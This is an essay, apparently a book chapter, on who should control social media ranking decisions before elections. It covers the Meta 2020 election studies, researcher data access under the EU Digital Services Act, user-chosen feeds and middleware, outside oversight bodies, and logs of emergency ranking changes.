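The most ambitious use of platform data so far shows why it matters who controls the conditions. During the 2020 election, 17 academics worked with Meta's researchers on Facebook and Instagram experiments. Meta did not pay the academics, and its *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes them as having full operational and intellectual independence.

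In an experiment that Andrew Guess and colleagues published in *Science*, some Facebook users had a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December while others kept the normal algorithm. Untrustworthy content made up a 40.9 percent smaller share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. The two groups' attitudes did not differ measurably, and the researchers concluded that social media algorithms may not be the root cause of trends such as rising polarization.

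But Facebook introduced its 63 emergency changes to the algorithm during the experiment, to limit false claims of voter fraud, and the paper did not report them. Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect of these changes with a separate Meta dataset that counts views of news links from more than a thousand outlets. Untrustworthy outlets' share of those views fell by about 24 percent after the election, in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

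As a rough estimate, if the whole 24 percent drop came from the emergency changes and applied throughout the experiment, Facebook's usual algorithm would have shown about 22 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41 percent less. The true correction is probably smaller, because the drop began nearly six weeks into the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of false stories after the election could have hidden part of the effect. So the algorithm probably reduced untrustworthy content, but by less than the paper suggests.

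The doubt about polarization is harder to resolve. The experiment compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that emergency changes had made unusually cautious, so it can't show what would have happened if people had left Facebook's everyday one. The researchers stand by their results, and had warned that a different ranking system might have produced others. *Science* published an editorial alongside the criticism. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that *Science*'s editors wanted to attach a more prominent caveat to the paper. Nyhan's experiment with like-minded sources belonged to the same project, but both of its groups kept the algorithm, so the emergency changes are less likely to have skewed the comparison.

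Nothing suggests that Facebook made the changes to influence the study. But Bagchi and colleagues worry that a company could do so if it knew researchers were watching, and that outsiders would struggle to notice.

The project had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who watched more than 500 hours of meetings. He considered the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not want them to become a model, calling the arrangement "independence by permission". In Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he explains that Meta funded the project. The academics controlled the designs and the interpretation, but they never held individual users' raw data and sometimes watched Meta's researchers run an analysis on a shared screen. Meta also refused to let them invent new kinds of intervention, which presumably ruled out anything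 like a bridging feed.

Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. In one case, Meta declined to give a team data on who follows whom. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding. Either way, academics can't ask about a ranking change they have never heard of, so the register of changes matters as much to auditors as the data do.

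### A legal right to the data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers who study systemic risks in the EU a right to data, so they no longer depend entirely on a company's goodwill. They can ask a very large platform directly for public data, such as posts and like counts, but they need a regulator's approval for non-public data. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) includes exposure logs, which record what the platform showed people, in the non-public category. An auditor of the imagined change would want these logs most.

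*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven criteria. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, request only what they need, study systemic risks or the measures against them, and publish the results free of charge. The regulator in the country where the platform is established decides on the application. That country is often Ireland, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in September 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher survey report* (2025).

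The system has been slow to start. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, told a conference in mid-September that regulators had not approved any. They appear not to have approved any by early December either.

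One rejected application came from two computer scientists and a lawyer at Dutch universities, who wanted TikTok data on how paid influencers and live streams had affected Romania's 2024 presidential vote. They applied on the day the portal opened, and about 80 working days later the Irish regulator told them that they had failed five of the seven criteria. The regulator did not accept their proof that they worked at universities, because the documents were not in one of its official languages. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) blame themselves for much of this, because they had treated a legal procedure as a grant proposal. They advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers and data protection officers from the start, and they defend strict safeguards for such sensitive data. Those safeguards are reasonable, but they favour large universities and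 long projects.

A tracking project at Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute found that X rejects about three quarters of researchers' applications for public data and TikTok approves about three quarters, as Bruns reports in *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (2026). Some platforms give reasons for rejection that the Act does not allow, and the data they provide have often been incomplete. X may become more open. According to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026), the compliance plan that the Commission accepted in July 2026 covers researchers' access, and X has six months to carry it out, which puts the deadline in mid-January 2027.

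The Act also leaves "data" undefined. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that companies use this gap to offer aggregated, anonymised datasets that they have defined themselves. In the imagined case, total views for each party would be enough to detect a platform-wide tilt, but to detect isolation an auditor would need to know which users saw which posts. EU rules do require platforms to document the data they share, including change logs, as the Croatian regulator HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access* explains. But these logs record changes to the dataset, and the Meta studies lacked a log of changes to the ranking.

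Researchers elsewhere have less access to platform data. X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The British taskforce whose report Boutopoulou led found that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Regulators also meet resistance. Meta, TikTok and X are contesting data demands from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and X called Ofcom's demand the "most burdensome" it had received from any regulator (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*).

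### Letting users choose

A company that lets users choose what they see doesn't have to defend a political mix. The simplest way to do this is to offer a chronological feed. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that in 2026 Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46 to 26 percent. But among the heaviest social media users, 44 percent preferred the algorithm and 38 percent the chronological feed.

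The heaviest users see the most posts, so counting votes by person could produce a different winner than counting them by hours spent scrolling. The heaviest users' preference may also be partly a product of the algorithm, since people who enjoy what it shows them tend to stay. People's stated preferences can also differ from their behavior. Hutchinson (2026) notes in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Meta and other companies have repeatedly argued that users claim to prefer chronological feeds but then engage less with them. Hutchinson questions whether less engagement is bad. A person who reads the newest posts for ten minutes and leaves may be satisfied.

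A chronological feed is a limited correction. After people turned off X's algorithm, they kept seeing accounts it had led them to follow. A chronological feed also removes ranking, so it doesn't help someone who wants a good ranking with less hostility.

Adjustable settings give users finer control. Cheng and colleagues suggest letting people instruct the feed in ordinary language and showing them a summary of the topics and perspectives they have been missing. In the imagined case, the platform could let users turn off the demotion of hostile posts. If one user in ten did so, and those users accounted for 30 percent of all views of hostile posts, the demotion would cut hostile views by 35 percent instead of 50. If the demotion were off by default, and the one user in ten who turned it on accounted for only 5 percent of hostile views, the cut would be 2.5 percent. The company can therefore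 respect users' choices and still decide most of the outcome by setting the default.

On Bluesky, anyone can build a custom feed, and users pick the ones they like. Condom-Tibau and colleagues explain that such open networks separate the protocol, which handles identity and the exchange of data, from the apps, feeds and moderation tools built on it. A user can change the ranking and keep the same account and contacts, whereas leaving Facebook means losing both. In Brady and colleagues' Bluesky experiment, people enjoyed a toned-down feed more than an engagement-driven one. The researchers assigned the feeds, so the result doesn't show how many people would have chosen the toned-down one.

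Middleware would bring the same choice to the big platforms. The platform would send its candidate posts to software the user had picked, which would return them in a new order. A newspaper's ranker might demote insults, a church's might demote swearing, and a third might show only posts that people on both sides approve of. Cheng and colleagues add that independent experts should audit the rankers and that users should be able to compare the results.

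Middleware has practical problems that its supporters have not fully solved. It has to read the posts in a user's feed to rank them, including posts that friends shared only with people they know, and those friends never agreed to let the provider read them. Someone also has to pay for the service, and a provider funded by advertising would have the same reason as the platform to maximise engagement. And a political party could offer its supporters a free ranker, leaving them with a narrow feed that they had knowingly chosen.

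Users who pick a calmer ranking are also probably those who needed it least, which strengthens Ovadya's case for changing the default instead.

### Handing the decision to outsiders

Meta has the best-known oversight board, which began taking cases in 2020. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations do not. When the Oversight Board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. Facebook refused to answer seven and part of two more, including one about how its news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. A board that rules on single posts also can't do much about ranking, because a single appeal couldn't show whether a ranking rule had harmed the author. To check the imagined change, a board would need the right to see test results and delay a launch.

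A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group that mirrors the population, hears from experts and campaigners, discusses a question and votes on it. It would meet Lazar's objection that company councils lack democratic authority better than a board of eminent people would, though nobody elects it either. In 2022 Meta and Stanford University organised something similar on a large scale, gathering about 6,000 people from 32 countries online to discuss bullying in virtual reality. But Meta chose the subject and was not bound by the results, and the subject was much less risky for the company than how many posts each party loses before an election.

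Letting all users vote is more direct, and Facebook once did this. Under its old rules, a vote on policy changes was binding if 30 percent of users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and nearly nine in ten opposed the changes. Facebook had roughly a billion users, so a binding vote needed about 300 million. The company went ahead with the changes and abolished the voting system. Cheng and colleagues propose a daily vote in which users set temporary priorities for the feed, such as more local news. Daily votes would attract the most active users, who are often the most partisan, and during a campaign the parties would surely organise their supporters to take part.

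Requiring approval from people who disagree with each other would make such organising less effective. Suppose the platform asks a random sample of users whether they accept the demotion of hostile posts, and 70 percent of those on the left say yes, along with 64 percent in the centre and 41 percent on the right. If the three groups make up 25, 40 and 35 percent of users, 57 percent approve overall. The change would pass by simple majority but fail under a rule that required a majority in every group. The company might then narrow the demotion to threats and calls for violence and ask again.

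This applies the Community Notes principle to a ranking rule instead of to individual notes. No large platform appears to have tried it. Its main weakness is that every side gets a veto, including one whose politicians benefit from hostile posts, and a veto leaves engagement ranking in place. The company also has to decide how many groups there are. A separatist party with 3 percent support would have a veto only if the company counted it as a group.

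### Keeping lobbyists out of ranking decisions

A company can also change which of its staff make the decisions. At Facebook, Joel Kaplan was responsible for relations with politicians and also had a strong say in reviewing ranking changes. Many newspapers try to keep advertising staff out of news decisions, and a platform could keep its government-relations staff out of ranking decisions. Those staff could still comment, since they may know that a rule will work badly in a particular country, but they would do so in writing so that auditors could read their comments.

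Separating ranking decisions from the staff who deal with politicians would remove one obvious conflict of interest with few drawbacks, though the only evidence for it is the disputed record of what happened at Facebook. Other conflicts would remain, because engineers have political opinions too and the separation would not bind the chief executive. Zuckerberg himself weakened Sparing Sharing, and no internal rule would restrain Musk at X. A chief executive who answers to politicians and also makes the final decisions on ranking would need an outside check.

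### Eight weeks before the election

The imagined company has little time, and some checks would finish long after the vote.

| Check | Earliest result | Before polling day? |
|---|---|---|
| Published plan, tests and effect on each side | Launch day | Yes |
| A switch that turns the demotion off | Launch day | Yes |
| Approval by a sample of users from each group | One or two weeks | Yes |
| Automated accounts | Two weeks after launch | Yes, if they were already running before it |
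| Browser extension | A few weeks | Only if volunteers have already installed it |
| Citizens' assembly | Several weekends | Only if its members are already in place |
| Non-public data under Article 40 | At least 16 weeks | No |

The most informative audit therefore comes too late to change anything, and the earlier checks rely mostly on the company's figures. A holdout, a group of users who don't get the change, would help because researchers would still have a comparison group when they got the data. Better still, the company could launch the change a year before the election, which would leave time to find out why if the right's share of views fell by four points instead of 1.3.

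A rule against late changes would be simple, but it could block useful ones. Facebook's emergency measures in 2020 were late changes, and they may have cut the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets by about a quarter. A platform facing false reports of closed polling stations shouldn't have to wait for a citizens' assembly before it responds.

The company could instead agree on a list of emergency measures months in advance, and the outside body would approve the list and the conditions for using each measure. Ranking staff would activate a measure without asking the lobbyists, but they would have to publish the time and the reason the same day and later explain why they ended it. Facebook withdrew several of its measures around the start of December 2020 and brought them back after the attack on the Capitol. With a dated log, the public and the academics then running experiments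 on its feed would have known about both changes.
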